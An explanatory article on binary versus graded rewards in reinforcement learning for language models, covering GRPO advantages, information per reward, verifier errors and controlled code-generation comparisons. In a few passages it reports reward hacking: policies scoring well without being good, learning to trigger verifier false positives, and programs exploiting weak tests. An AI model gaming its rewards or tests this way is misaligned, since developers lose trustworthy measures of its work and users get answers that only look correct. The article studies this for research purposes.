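# Pass/fail and graded rewards in language model training: what turning a score into 0 or 1 changes

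## How answers are scored in training, and where a score becomes pass or fail

After a language model has learned to predict text, its developers usually train it further by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to prompts, a program or another model scores them, and the training algorithm changes the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The score for one answer is its reward. In many systems the reward is either 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail. In others it is graded, which means it has more than two levels, such as the share of tests that a program passes or a quality score with decimals. Even with the same model and prompts, the two kinds of reward can reinforce different answers and different bad habits.

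### The training loop

The usual name for the model in training is the policy. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible answer and then draws one at random, so the same question asked sixteen times can bring sixteen different answers. One step of training runs like this:

1. The training program picks a batch of prompts.
2. The policy samples several answers to each prompt. The answers to one prompt form a group.
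3. A scorer gives every answer a reward.
4. The algorithm compares each reward with the rest of its group and computes an advantage, which is positive for an answer above the group's average and negative for one below it.
5. The algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a reasoning model this way. For the first version, R1-Zero, each training step used 32 questions with 16 answers each, and training ran for 10,400 steps.

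The algorithm behind that run was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), measures each answer against the prediction of a separate "value model", typically about as large as the policy itself. GRPO saves that expense by using the group's own average as the yardstick:

A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

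Suppose four answers to a question earn 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the passing answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failing answer gets −0.58. Giving a pass a reward of 10 instead of 1, or adding a constant to every reward, would not change these advantages, because they depend only on the relative spacing of the rewards. If all four answers pass or all four fail, they form a zero-variance group, in which every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt in that step.

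The formula works with both pass/fail and graded rewards. *DeepSeekMath* first applied it to graded scores from a reward model, with 64 answers per question, and DeepSeek later applied it to rewards of 1 or 0.

Each update multiplies two things, which Lambert describes in *Reinforcement Learning* as the direction in which to move the parameters to make an answer more likely, and a number for how good the answer was, called the advantage. A positive number moves the parameters in that direction and a negative one moves them the other way. To keep the steps small, a clipping rule limits how much one update can improve the training objective by changing an answer's probability, and a penalty grows as the policy drifts from a reference copy of itself. When the reward arrives only at the end, every token (a word or piece of a word) in the answer receives the same advantage. A mistake in the middle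 of an answer that ends correctly is therefore reinforced as much as the good steps around it.

Researchers track progress with the success rate p, the probability that one sampled answer passes, and pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers passes. For a single prompt and independent samples, pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.1, pass@1 is 10% and pass@10 is about 65%. This formula can't be applied to a success rate averaged over many prompts, because policies with the same average pass@1 can differ in pass@10. A policy that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest scores 50% on both measures, while one that solves every problem half the time has a pass@1 of 50% and a pass@10 of 99.9%. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, R1-Zero's average pass@1 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

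### Where the scores come from

The simplest scorer is an answer checker. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the example of a model asked for the sum of all primes below 20. The model puts its final answer, 77, in a marked box. A short pattern-matching rule extracts the number and compares it with the answer key. They match, so the reward is 1. DeepSeek scored about 26,000 mathematics questions this way and left out proofs because it is hard to determine whether they are correct.

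Programs are usually scored with a set of unit tests, each of which runs the program on an input and compares the output with the expected one. In Lambert's example, the program is a function for the Fibonacci numbers, and the tests check that inputs 0, 1 and 10 return 0, 1 and 55. Many developers give a reward of 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise, while others give partial credit in proportion to the number of tests passed.

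Answer checkers and unit tests are both verifiers, which are programs or models that decide whether an answer is correct. A false positive is a wrong answer that the verifier passes, such as a function that returns 0, 1 and 55 for the three tested inputs and nonsense for all others. A false negative is a right answer that the verifier fails. Gupta and Joshi (2026) give an example in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, in which a checker that compares strings of characters rejects "0.5" because the key has "1/2". They express the false-positive rate as a share of the wrong answers and the false-negative rate as a share of the right ones, so the sum of the two rates is generally not the error rate for all answers.

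Plenty of prompts have no key at all. If a user asks for an explanation of opportunity cost, one answer may be clearer or more complete than another without either being "correct". Here developers use a reward model, which they train on pairs of answers with a label for the better one. It learns to output a number r for each answer such that

P(answer A beats answer B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

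A has a 73% chance of winning if its score is 1 point higher, and a 95% chance if it is 3 points higher. Only the gap enters the formula, so adding 5 to every score would not change the model's predictions. A reward-model score of zero therefore has no fixed meaning, which makes it harder to set a pass mark on the scale. People traditionally provide the labels, but a model can do it too. For its helpfulness reward model, DeepSeek collected 66,000 pairs and had another of its models, DeepSeek-V3, compare the answers.

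DeepSeek-V3 was acting there as an LLM judge, a language model prompted to grade another model's answers. The same company used it in two ways. To label the pairs, it chose among five verdicts, ranging from one answer being significantly better, through a tie, to the other being significantly better, and the developers averaged four verdicts per pair. To select training examples for reasoning, it was given a question, a reference answer and the policy's answer, and had to reply "correct" or "incorrect". A judge can therefore give either a graded score or a pass/fail one, depending on its prompt.

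### Three places where a score becomes pass or fail

Binarizing a score means replacing a number that could take many values with one of two values, and this can happen at different points in training.

An answer may be reduced to pass or fail inside the verifier. A mathematics checker that compares 76 with 77 returns a fail, as it would for 12 or an empty box. Because the checker returns only pass or fail, a designer who wanted partial credit would have to build another scorer.

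A designer who uses a threshold discards a finer score that already exists. An answer with score s earns 1 if s ≥ τ and 0 otherwise, where τ is the threshold. The score might be a reward model's output or a judge's mark out of ten. Rewarding only programs that pass every test is also a threshold, with τ = 100% on the test pass rate, the share of a task's tests that one program passes. The count of passed tests is usually available from the test runner, but this threshold is easy to overlook because "all tests pass" sounds like a natural verdict on the program.

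The last place where a score becomes pass or fail is a filter on training data. In rejection sampling, developers sample many answers, keep those that pass and train the model to imitate them. Guo and colleagues collected about 600,000 reasoning examples by keeping only correct answers. A discarded answer has no effect on the imitation step, whereas in GRPO a failing answer in a group that also has passing ones gets a negative advantage, so the update makes it less likely.

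### Why designers chose pass/fail

*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR) for training on a verifier's verdicts. The paper describes a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The team gave a constant reward α for a verifiably correct answer and 0 for any other, and set α to 10 after pilot runs. They trained with PPO on about 30,000 prompts. Half were mathematics problems from the GSM8K and MATH datasets, and the other half included instructions that a program can check, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. Lambert recalls that the group first planned to call the method "reinforcement learning with ground truth rewards". "Verifiable" fitted better because a program or a three-paragraph text can be checked for correctness without a single true answer to compare it with.

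Before the name RLVR existed, several groups had already trained models on the correctness of mathematical answers or the results of running code. The Tülu team presented its method as a simplified form of that work and used it in training a general-purpose model. Scores rose modestly at first. For the model with 8 billion parameters, the RLVR stage raised the GSM8K score from 84.3 to 87.6 and the MATH score from 42.0 to 43.7. For the 70-billion model, the GSM8K score stayed at 93.5. DeepSeek's much longer training runs later made the method famous.

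Both teams had practical reasons for preferring a verifier. Lambert and colleagues tried adding a reward model's score to the verifier's verdict on GSM8K, but the verdict alone gave better results, apparently because the extra score added noise. Guo and colleagues wanted to rely as little as possible on human labelling. They also avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen reward hacking, in which a policy finds answers that score well without being good, and because retraining a reward model takes a lot of computing power and complicates the training process. They used reward models for general helpfulness and harmlessness, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. A verifier took little computing power to run and needed nobody to grade the policy's answers, though somebody had to supply the key or the tests. It also seemed hard to game, but Gupta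 and Joshi have since presented evidence that policies learn to trigger false positives in some verifiers.

These are good reasons to prefer a fixed rule to a learned model, but much weaker reasons to prefer two reward levels to many. Counting the tests an answer passes takes no more computation or human labour than checking whether it passes all of them, so the case for all-or-nothing scoring has to rest on how it affects learning. DeepSeek used a graded rule in the same project. To stop the model from mixing languages, it added a reward equal to the proportion of words in the target language. The well-known pass/fail rewards also had more than two values in practice. DeepSeek added a format reward to the accuracy reward, with equal weight, for placing the reasoning between the required tags, and the Tülu team gave a penalty of 10 to answers that hit the length limit before finishing.

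### Eight programs and ten tests

For example, a policy receives one programming problem and writes a group of eight programs. Each program runs against the same ten tests.

| Program | Tests passed | All-or-nothing reward | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| C | 9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| D | 6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| E | 5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| F | 3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| G | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| H | 0 | 0 | 0 |

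The test pass rate is the share of tests that a single program passes, which is 90% for program B. The success rate is the share of the policy's programs that reach the pass mark τ, so it depends on where τ is set. Of the same eight programs, one passes when all ten tests are required, three pass at τ = 90%, and five pass at τ = 50%. GRPO also computes different advantages from the two columns of rewards, so the same programs lead to different updates.

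Whoever sets the reward for a task like this needs to know what the column of 0s has erased and what the update makes of the single 1. After that come the decisions:

- whether programs B to F should earn anything for the tests they pass;
- how often the verifier may be wrong before its verdicts are unfit for training;
- where to put the threshold, if the score comes from a reward model or a judge;
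- whether to combine a pass/fail check with a finer score, and in what way;
- which answers to keep, if the model is to learn by imitating the good ones;
- how to keep the policy trying different approaches once one of them has begun to pass;
- what to pay for a wrong answer, and what for an "I don't know";
- how to guard against answers that collect the reward without doing the task.

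## What information a pass/fail reward loses, and what the update does with the rest

All-or-nothing scoring gives the same score of 0 to seven of the eight programs in the example, although two of them passed nine tests and two passed none. Information theory measures this loss in bits.

### How many bits a verdict carries

An outcome with probability q carries −log₂ q bits, so rare outcomes carry more than expected ones. If the policy's success rate on a prompt is p, a pass carries −log₂ p bits and a fail carries −log₂(1 − p). The average over both is the entropy of the verdict:

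H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A pass/fail verdict carries the most information on average, 1 bit, when the model's pass rate p on a prompt is 0.5. The average falls to 0.47 bits at p = 0.1 and 0.08 bits at p = 0.01. At p = 0.01, a pass carries 6.6 bits, but 99 in 100 verdicts are fails, which carry less than 0.02 bits each.

One of the eight programs passes, so with p = 1/8 each pass/fail verdict carries 0.54 bits. The number of tests passed can take eleven values, from 0 to 10, so a partial-credit score can carry at most log₂ 11, or 3.46 bits. If we use the frequencies in this group as probabilities, the score carries 2.5 bits.

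The eight programs form 28 pairs. Partial credit ranks 26 of them, since B ties with C and G ties with H. All-or-nothing scoring ranks only the seven pairs that include A, so it loses the order among the failures. A lower threshold also loses the order among the passes. At τ = 50%, program A, which passes ten tests, and program E, which passes five, both earn 1.

Binarizing adds no information about the answer to make up for this. The scorer computes the verdict from the finer score, so an algorithm that has the score can always compute the verdict, but one that has only the verdict can't recover the score.

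The peak at 50% suggests which prompts are worth the computing time. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a training method around it in *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*. They sampled eight attempts per task. When only one or two passed, they made the task easier by starting new attempts partway through a passing one. When six or seven passed, they made it harder by starting new attempts partway through a failing one. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, a model with 14 billion parameters trained this way reached ordinary training's best score in 170 steps instead of 300. In a mathematics run with a smaller model, the full method cut the number of training steps by a factor of 1.92, but only by 1.13 when the team didn't make easy prompts harder. That fits the entropy formula, in which a success rate of 7/8 is as uninformative as one of 1/8. These are single training runs,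 so some of the difference may be luck.

### The argument that training yields one bit per answer

Several writers have used this arithmetic to argue that reinforcement learning extracts very little from each answer. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a study by the AI company Thinking Machines of how few parameters a model needs to change to learn, gives the most careful version. Each update multiplies a direction by the advantage. That direction depends only on the policy and the answer, which both exist before the scorer runs, so any information about what the scorer rewards must come through the advantage. If the advantage can take B values, an answer provides at most log₂ B bits, or one bit when there are two values, however large the model is.

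If each answer supplies at most one bit, a small set of trainable parameters should have room for everything the model learns. Thinking Machines tested this by training on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 answers each, or about 320,000 bits in all. It used LoRA, which freezes the model and trains a small add-on. The smallest LoRA for an 8-billion-parameter model has about 3 million parameters, and training it worked as well as training the whole model. By the same count, DeepSeek's R1-Zero run, with 5.3 million answers, took in at most 5.3 million bits. Thinking Machines presents the figure as an upper limit that may hold only for methods of this kind. The actual amount can be lower, since a policy that never earns any reward learns nothing.

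The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) spreads the one bit, at most, that a pass/fail reward carries over the length of the answer. A model that reasons for more than 10,000 tokens before it is graded receives less than 0.0001 bits per token. Pretraining, the earlier stage in which the model learns to predict the next token of existing text, supplies perhaps 3 bits per token even towards its end. For tasks that take a million tokens, the ratio is about a million to one.

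The blog post *bits per sample* adds that a pass/fail verdict conveys much less than the right answer when the model rarely succeeds. Take a question with a one-token answer that the model gets right once in 100,000 tries. Showing it the correct token conveys about 17 bits, while a verdict on its own guess conveys 0.0002 bits on average. The verdict conveys more only once the model succeeds more than half the time. At a 90% success rate, the verdict conveys 0.47 bits and the correct token 0.15.

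Reinforcement learning can work well even though pass/fail rewards carry so few bits. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, notes that a model can go from barely doing a task to doing it almost perfectly within a few hundred or thousand steps. It suggests that this happens because the verdict concerns exactly what the developers want, while most of the bits in pretraining concern the wording of text that has little to do with the task. As support, it cites developers' experience with training a model to imitate its own successful answers, which provides a signal on every token but tends to work less well than reinforcement learning on the verdicts. The essay reports no experiment of its own, but its point about relevance seems right, and it applies to partial credit as well. Going from two reward levels to eleven raises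 the maximum information per reward from 1 bit to 3.46, but whether the extra bits are useful depends on what they are about. According to the Oxford Martin essay, a model is unlikely to extract more than a few useful bits even from a reward written as a 32-bit number.

### When the discarded detail is noise

Entropy measures how unpredictable a score is, so even a broken scorer's output can have high entropy. Suppose half of a policy's answers are right and a verifier judges 90% of answers correctly, with right and wrong answers equally likely to be misjudged. Its verdicts split evenly, so their entropy is 1 bit, but each verdict carries only 0.53 bits of information about whether the answer is right. At 75% accuracy a verdict carries 0.19 bits, and a coin toss carries none, though the entropy is still 1 bit in both cases. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) makes the same distinction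 for human comparisons. When people's choices between two answers split evenly, the answers may be equally good or the people may not have been paying attention, and the split alone isn't enough to distinguish the two.

A count of passed tests has a similar weakness. Program D passed six of the ten tests and program F passed three. If D has the right algorithm and a small bug, the gap between their scores is useful. But if four of the tests check trivial inputs for which the right output is 0, a program that always prints 0 passes those four and outscores F, which may be a serious attempt.

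An LLM judge that has to give a mark assigns a probability to every possible mark, and developers normally keep only the most probable one, which amounts to rounding. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) instead averaged all the marks, weighted by probability. Suppose a judge puts 60% on a mark of 4 and 40% on a 5 for one answer, and 90% on a 4 and 10% on a 5 for another. Keeping the most probable mark gives both answers a 4, while averaging gives them 4.4 and 4.1. Both methods use the same judge, so averaging adds no knowledge and only keeps information that rounding would discard.

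The main test used 200 attempts at tasks from Terminal-Bench V2, a command-line benchmark. With one evaluation per comparison, the ordinary judge gave tied marks in 26.7% of comparisons, and averaging 16 evaluations reduced this to 5.5%. The continuous score produced no ties. It ranked a successful attempt above a failed one 74.7% of the time with one evaluation and 77.5% with 16. The ordinary judge needed 16 evaluations to match the continuous score with one. On RoboRewardBench, where a judge watches two videos of a robot and picks the one that shows more progress, accuracy was 70.8% with discrete marks and 87.4% with the continuous score. Part of that gap may be because the continuous score was an average of eight evaluations.

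So rounding did throw away something useful. How much of it was useful is clearer from a single pair of attempts that Kwok and colleagues had the judge score 100 times:

| Score | Right attempt higher | Tie | Wrong attempt higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete, 1 to 5 | 12 | 88 | 0 |
| Continuous, 5 levels | 69 | 0 | 31 |
| Continuous, 20 levels | 77 | 0 | 23 |

A judge scored two rewrites of a slow database query, only one of which had been properly checked against the original. When the scores were rounded to five levels, the judge rarely scored the rewrites differently, but its ranking was correct every time it did. Leaving the scores unrounded on the same five-level scale turned the 88 ties into 57 more correct rankings and 31 wrong ones. Random guessing would have given about 44 of each, so the added detail was useful but still wrong about a third of the time. In training, a tie gives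 both answers the same advantage, while a wrong ranking favours the worse one. A designer who replaces ties with noisy rankings is relying on the correct ones to outweigh the wrong ones over many updates.

The score differences that a pass/fail reward discards do not always reflect better answers. *Physics-R1* (Yang, 2026) compared a pass/fail reward for physics problems with a finer one that added small bonuses for a boxed answer, recognizable units and well-formed fractions. In one example, the right answer is 19.6 newtons. A solution that makes an arithmetic slip and ends at 19.8 earns 0.25, while one that ends at 42.0 but has neater formulas earns 0.45. In that group of eight answers, the GRPO formula gives these two advantages of −0.96 and −0.45, whereas pass/fail scoring would have given both −1. Over all the groups that Yang measured, the finer reward reordered 14.3% of the pairs of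 answers, and 87% of the reordered pairs consisted of two wrong answers. Here the discarded information is mostly a ranking of wrong answers by their formatting. The number of tests passed measures success at the task more directly, though how directly depends on who wrote the tests.

### What the update makes of the eight programs

The GRPO formula uses the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, which are 0.125 and 0.33 under all-or-nothing scoring and 0.525 and 0.37 under partial credit.

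| Program | Tests passed | Advantage, all-or-nothing | Advantage, partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | +2.65 | +1.27 |
| B | 9 | −0.38 | +1.00 |
| C | 9 | −0.38 | +1.00 |
| D | 6 | −0.38 | +0.20 |
| E | 5 | −0.38 | −0.07 |
| F | 3 | −0.38 | −0.60 |
| G | 0 | −0.38 | −1.41 |
| H | 0 | −0.38 | −1.41 |

Under all-or-nothing scoring, the update pushes B down as hard as H, although B may be one line away from correct. Partial credit avoids that, but it also reinforces B, C and D, which all fail the task, because they score above the group's average. Together they receive 2.21 of the 3.48 units of upward push. The push on A, the only correct program, falls by half.

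It has to fall, because the squares of the advantages in a group always add up to the number of answers, unless the rewards are all equal. The two columns differ only in how they divide that total among the answers. A's share is seven-eighths under all-or-nothing scoring and one-fifth under partial credit. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the advantages a variance of 1 whichever reward is used, so one of Yang's arguments for pass/fail rewards, that they give the advantages the largest possible variance, fails.

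All-or-nothing scoring raises the chance that a program passes every test, whereas partial credit raises the average share of tests passed. A policy that wrote program B every time would average 0.9 under partial credit and never solve the problem.

Partial credit does not always favor such programs, though. Suppose the policy improves until one program in a group of eight passes all ten tests and the other seven pass nine. The rewards are 1 and 0.9, with a mean of 0.9125 and a standard deviation of 0.033. The advantages are then +2.65 and −0.38, the same as under all-or-nothing scoring.

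This is no coincidence. Let a pass pay a and a fail pay b, with a greater than b, and let p be the share of the group that passes. The mean is b + p(a − b) and the standard deviation is (a − b)√(p(1 − p)). When the formula divides one by the other, a − b cancels:

advantage of a pass = √((1 − p)/p)

advantage of a fail = −√(p/(1 − p))

Subtracting the mean reward and dividing by the standard deviation cancels any constant added to the rewards and any positive factor multiplying them. Rewards of 0 and 1 therefore train the model in the same way as −1 and +1. With one pass in eight, rewards of 0 and 1 have a mean of 0.125 and a standard deviation of 0.33, so the passing answer gets 0.875 / 0.33 = 2.65. Rewards of −1 and +1 have a mean of −0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.66, so it gets 1.75 / 0.66 = 2.65 again. A failed answer is also discouraged equally whether its reward is 0 or −1.

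The cancellation can defeat a designer who wants some prompts to count for more. Tan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Video-ToC*, trained a model to answer questions about videos, and wanted to pay more for the questions that require reasoning. They had a model answer each question several times without reasoning, and set a smaller payment for a correct answer the more often it succeeded. As they worked out, the payment cancels inside each group, so an easy question and a hard one would have produced the same advantages. They had to multiply the advantages by the payment after the normalization. (Their formula for the standard deviation divides by one less than the group size, as some implementations do. With one pass in eight it gives +2.47 and −0.35.)

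Rewards of 0 and 1 produce the same advantages as −1 and +1 if the algorithm subtracts the group mean and divides by the standard deviation. An algorithm that only subtracts the mean takes steps twice as large with −1 and +1, which a designer can undo by halving the learning rate. With a third reward level, the choice of values matters even after dividing by the standard deviation. If a group contains passes, fails and, say, answers that hit a length penalty, the spacing between the three values affects every advantage.

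### The function of p that each method climbs

Both formulas depend on p, so a pass or fail has a different weight on a hard prompt than on an easy one. A pass gets +2.65 at p = 1/8 but only +0.38 at p = 7/8, where the rare fail gets −2.65. Davis and Recht (2025) derived the objective behind this weighting in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* They showed that, when the reward is pass/fail, several common methods each raise the average over prompts of some increasing function of p, and that the function differs between methods.

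Here ∇p is the change in parameters that raises p fastest, and S is the gradient of the log-probability of one sampled answer, which is the direction that makes that answer more likely. The derivation uses the fact that S times the answer's probability is the gradient of that probability. It also uses the fact that S averages to zero over all the answers the policy might give, because their probabilities always sum to 1.

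1. REINFORCE, the oldest of these methods, multiplies S by the reward and averages. Failing answers contribute nothing, and the passing ones add up to the gradient of their total probability, which is ∇p. So REINFORCE climbs p itself.
2. Rejection sampling averages S over the passing answers only. They make up a fraction p of all answers, so this average is ∇p/p, which is the gradient of log p.
3. GRPO subtracts the mean reward, which changes nothing on average because S averages to zero. Then it divides by the standard deviation, √(p(1 − p)). The result, ∇p/√(p(1 − p)), is the gradient of 2 arcsin √p.

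The slope of each function is the weight that the method gives to a small gain in p. The table omits GRPO's factor of 2, which acts like a change in the learning rate. The last two rows use Davis and Recht's formula for finite groups, with groups of 16.

| Method | Function | Slope at p = 0.01 | Slope at p = 0.5 | Slope at p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | p | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rejection sampling | about log p | 100 | 2 | 1.01 |
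| GRPO | about arcsin √p | 5.0 | 1 | 5.0 |
| Rejection sampling, groups of 16 | | 14.9 | 2.0 | 1.01 |
| GRPO, groups of 16 | | 1.9 | 0.97 | 1.9 |

REINFORCE gives a one-percentage-point gain in pass rate the same weight on every prompt. Rejection sampling gives much more weight to gains on hard prompts, and GRPO gives more weight to gains on prompts the model almost always fails or almost always passes. For example, raising the pass rate on one prompt from 50% to 60% counts as much as raising it on another from 1% to 11% under REINFORCE, from 1% to 1.2% under rejection sampling, and from 1% to 4% under GRPO. GRPO also gives about as much weight to a gain from 99% to 100% as to one from 50% to 60%. This may suit a designer who needs reliability, but it may waste effort for one who would rather solve new problems.

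The large slopes at 1% assume very large groups. A group of 16 answers to such a prompt contains no passing answer 85% of the time, and then there is no update. For rejection sampling with M answers, the slope is (1 − (1 − p)^M)/p, which never exceeds M. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expands the gradient of log p as the gradient of pass@1, plus half that of pass@2, plus a third that of pass@3, and so on. REINFORCE keeps only the first term. According to *RL2ML* (2026), averaging over the passing answers among M samples gives, on average, exactly the first M terms. A bigger group therefore reduces the noise and also changes the objective, giving more weight to prompts that the policy solves once in dozens of attempts.

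The size of the update depends on ∇p as well as the slope, and ∇p shrinks at both ends, where almost all answers get the same reward. It equals p(1 − p) times the contrast between the average S of passing answers and the average S of failing ones. Multiplying by the slope gives the contrast a weight of p(1 − p) under REINFORCE, √(p(1 − p)) under GRPO and 1 − p under rejection sampling. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) derives the first two weights, the first of them for a version of REINFORCE that subtracts the average of the other rewards. Given equal contrast and large groups, the update on a 1% prompt is 4% as large as on a 50% prompt under REINFORCE, 20% as large under GRPO and twice as large under rejection sampling. On a 99% prompt the figures are 4%, 20% and 2%, in the same order. GRPO's update is therefore still largest on prompts the policy solves half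 the time, despite the steep slopes at the ends.

Nobody seems to have a strong argument for any one of these functions. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) points out that statisticians use 2 arcsin √p to make the sampling noise in a measured proportion roughly the same size at every p. That makes GRPO's choice look less arbitrary, but it isn't a reason to train the model to improve on that scale. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* favours the logarithm because its later terms reward rare successes, which matter most when p is small. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any function to p itself. With a single prompt, the choice doesn't change the goal, since whatever raises p raises every increasing function of it. With many prompts and a model flexible enough to solve them all, the best outcome under every function is a 100% success rate on every prompt. Davis and Recht compare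 the dispute to an older one about which error measure to use when training a classifier, where the answer varied by task. But most training runs stop well before every prompt is solved, and until then the function determines which prompts get the model's limited capacity first.

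## Choosing between all-or-nothing and partial credit

In most of the controlled comparisons so far, models trained with partial credit did not solve more problems than models trained with all-or-nothing scoring. Partial credit is attractive for hard problems because it can distinguish between failed attempts. If none of sixteen programs passes every test, all-or-nothing scoring gives them all 0 and the model learns nothing from the group, while partial credit scores a program that passes nine tests above one that passes none.

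### The same training run with two rewards

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, ran the fullest comparison. They trained three models on 3,521 programming problems and tested them on 403 others, all from two collections of competition-style problems, LiveCodeBench and LeetCodeDataset. Each run took 768 steps, with 64 problems per step and 16 programs per problem. The runs in each pair differed only in whether the reward was all-or-nothing or the share of tests passed. One pair used RLOO ("REINFORCE leave-one-out") instead of GRPO. RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other answers in the group from each answer's reward and does not divide by the standard deviation.

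| Model and algorithm | pass@1, all-or-nothing | pass@1, partial credit | pass@16, all-or-nothing | pass@16, partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

The two rewards gave pass@1 scores within 0.3 points of each other in three of the four pairs. In the fourth, the score with partial credit was 2.2 points lower. Pass@16 was lower with partial credit in all four pairs, by 1.7 to 2.3 points.

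When trained with GRPO, the DeepSeek model learned faster at first with partial credit, but all-or-nothing scoring caught up. The early lead was smaller with RLOO. Li and colleagues suggest that GRPO's division by the standard deviation magnifies small differences in partial credit when few programs pass. In the earlier group, where one program passed ten tests and the other seven passed nine, GRPO gives the best program an advantage of +2.65, while RLOO gives it +0.1.

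The DeepSeek model also learned to solve nearly the same problems with either reward. With GRPO, both versions solved 2,650 of the training problems at least once in sixteen attempts and both failed 774, so they agreed on 97%. They agreed on 94% of the test problems. Of the rest, the all-or-nothing model solved fifteen and the partial-credit model solved eight. If the two rewards were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about one time in five. The all-or-nothing model scored higher on pass@16 in all four pairs, but the pairs share the same test problems, and Li and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars. The results are good evidence that partial credit brought no lasting gain, and weaker evidence that it did harm.

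Two refinements did not change this. Giving harder tests more weight gave a pass@1 of 40.4% and a pass@16 of 55.3%. Using partial credit for the first 256 steps and all-or-nothing scoring for the rest gave 40.6% and 57.8%, nearly the same as using all-or-nothing scoring throughout.

### Why the extra signal led nowhere

One possible explanation is that programs tend to pass all of a problem's tests or none of them, in which case partial credit would hardly differ from a verdict. Li and colleagues ruled this out. Among the groups in which rewards differed at all, 77.5% contained at least three different rewards, and 47.2% of the programs in them earned something between 0 and 1. The signal was there, so they examined which way it pushed the model:

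1. They took an early version of the model from a partial-credit run, and 392 problems for which none of its sixteen programs passed every test.
2. For each problem they obtained a correct program from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1.
3. They applied one small GRPO update, using the sixteen failed programs and their partial credit.
4. They measured whether the update made the correct program more or less likely.

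On average, the partial-credit update barely changed the correct program's probability. When the researchers applied the update for one program at a time, some updates made the correct program more likely and others made it less likely, so the effects largely cancelled. All-or-nothing scoring would not have changed the probability at all, since every program being scored had failed.

They also checked that the probe could detect progress. When they added a reworded copy of the correct program to the group, the original became clearly more likely under both rewards. This test is easy to pass because the copy closely resembles the program whose probability they measured. A problem also usually has many correct programs, and an update might favour one that the probe did not include. Still, the finding is consistent with the training runs, in which partial credit produced many updates but few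 extra solutions.

To find out why the effects cancelled, the researchers asked DeepSeek-R1 to compare each failed program with the correct one. They counted a failed program as helpful if it was close to the correct one and a small fix would probably repair it, and as harmful if it used a different core algorithm, relied on tricks that suited the tests, or was too slow. In 225 of the 392 groups (57.4%), at least one harmful program had a positive advantage while at least one helpful program had a negative one.

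One problem asks for a grid in which each entry is the product of all the other entries, modulo 12,345. A program can multiply all the entries and divide by each one in turn. This passes 84% of the tests, but the product grows so large that the program eventually runs out of time. Another program used a sounder method but contained a logical error and scored lower, so partial credit made the first program more likely and the second less likely.

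The 57.4% figure depends on the judge. It fell to 41.9% when the researchers removed each program's test pass rate from the judge's instructions, and ranged from 21.5% to 26.6% with GPT-5.4 as the judge. It also counts any group with at least one conflicting pair among its sixteen programs, which is an easy condition to meet. In 36.5% of the 318 groups that contained both harmful and helpful programs, the best-scoring harmful program passed more tests than the best-scoring helpful one. This share varied less, staying between 28.8% and 37.4% across all judges and prompts.

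### Partial credit as an average of pass/fail rewards

A program that passes six of ten tests would earn a pass at a threshold of one test, at two tests, and so on up to six, and a fail at the other four thresholds. The average of those ten verdicts is 0.6, which is its partial credit. The same holds for every score on an evenly spaced scale:

partial credit = average of the pass/fail rewards at all the thresholds

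Of the eight programs in the earlier example, six pass at thresholds of 10%, 20% and 30%, five at 40% and 50%, four at 60%, three at 70%, 80% and 90%, and one at 100%. The success rates at these ten thresholds average 0.525, which is the group's mean partial credit. Maximizing partial credit therefore means maximizing the average of ten success rates, and the rate of fully solving the problem makes up only one-tenth of the weight.

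Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, tested pass/fail rewards with thresholds based on input length. Small inputs show whether a program gives right answers, and large ones also show whether it is fast enough. The researchers trained a separate model for each of six settings, five with cut-offs from 100 to 1,000,000 characters and one with no limit. Each model received a reward of 1 for passing every test up to its cut-off.

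For their model with 32 billion parameters, the cut-off barely changed the share of hard LiveCodeBench problems it solved, but it did change how the model failed. With a low cut-off, more programs ran out of time or memory, and with a high one, more gave wrong answers. On a problem about horizontal bars falling through a grid, the model trained on small inputs tried a fast method, switched to a slow simulation when that failed, and solved the problem in all five attempts. The model trained on all inputs kept repairing the fast method and failed all five.

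The partial-credit reward gave a program one-sixth for each cut-off it passed, so it equalled the average of the six pass/fail rewards. It made rewards smoother during training but did not raise the final solve rate, and the model's mix of failures stayed on the same trade-off. A second version, which based the reward on the logarithm of the smallest input on which the program failed, did slightly worse.

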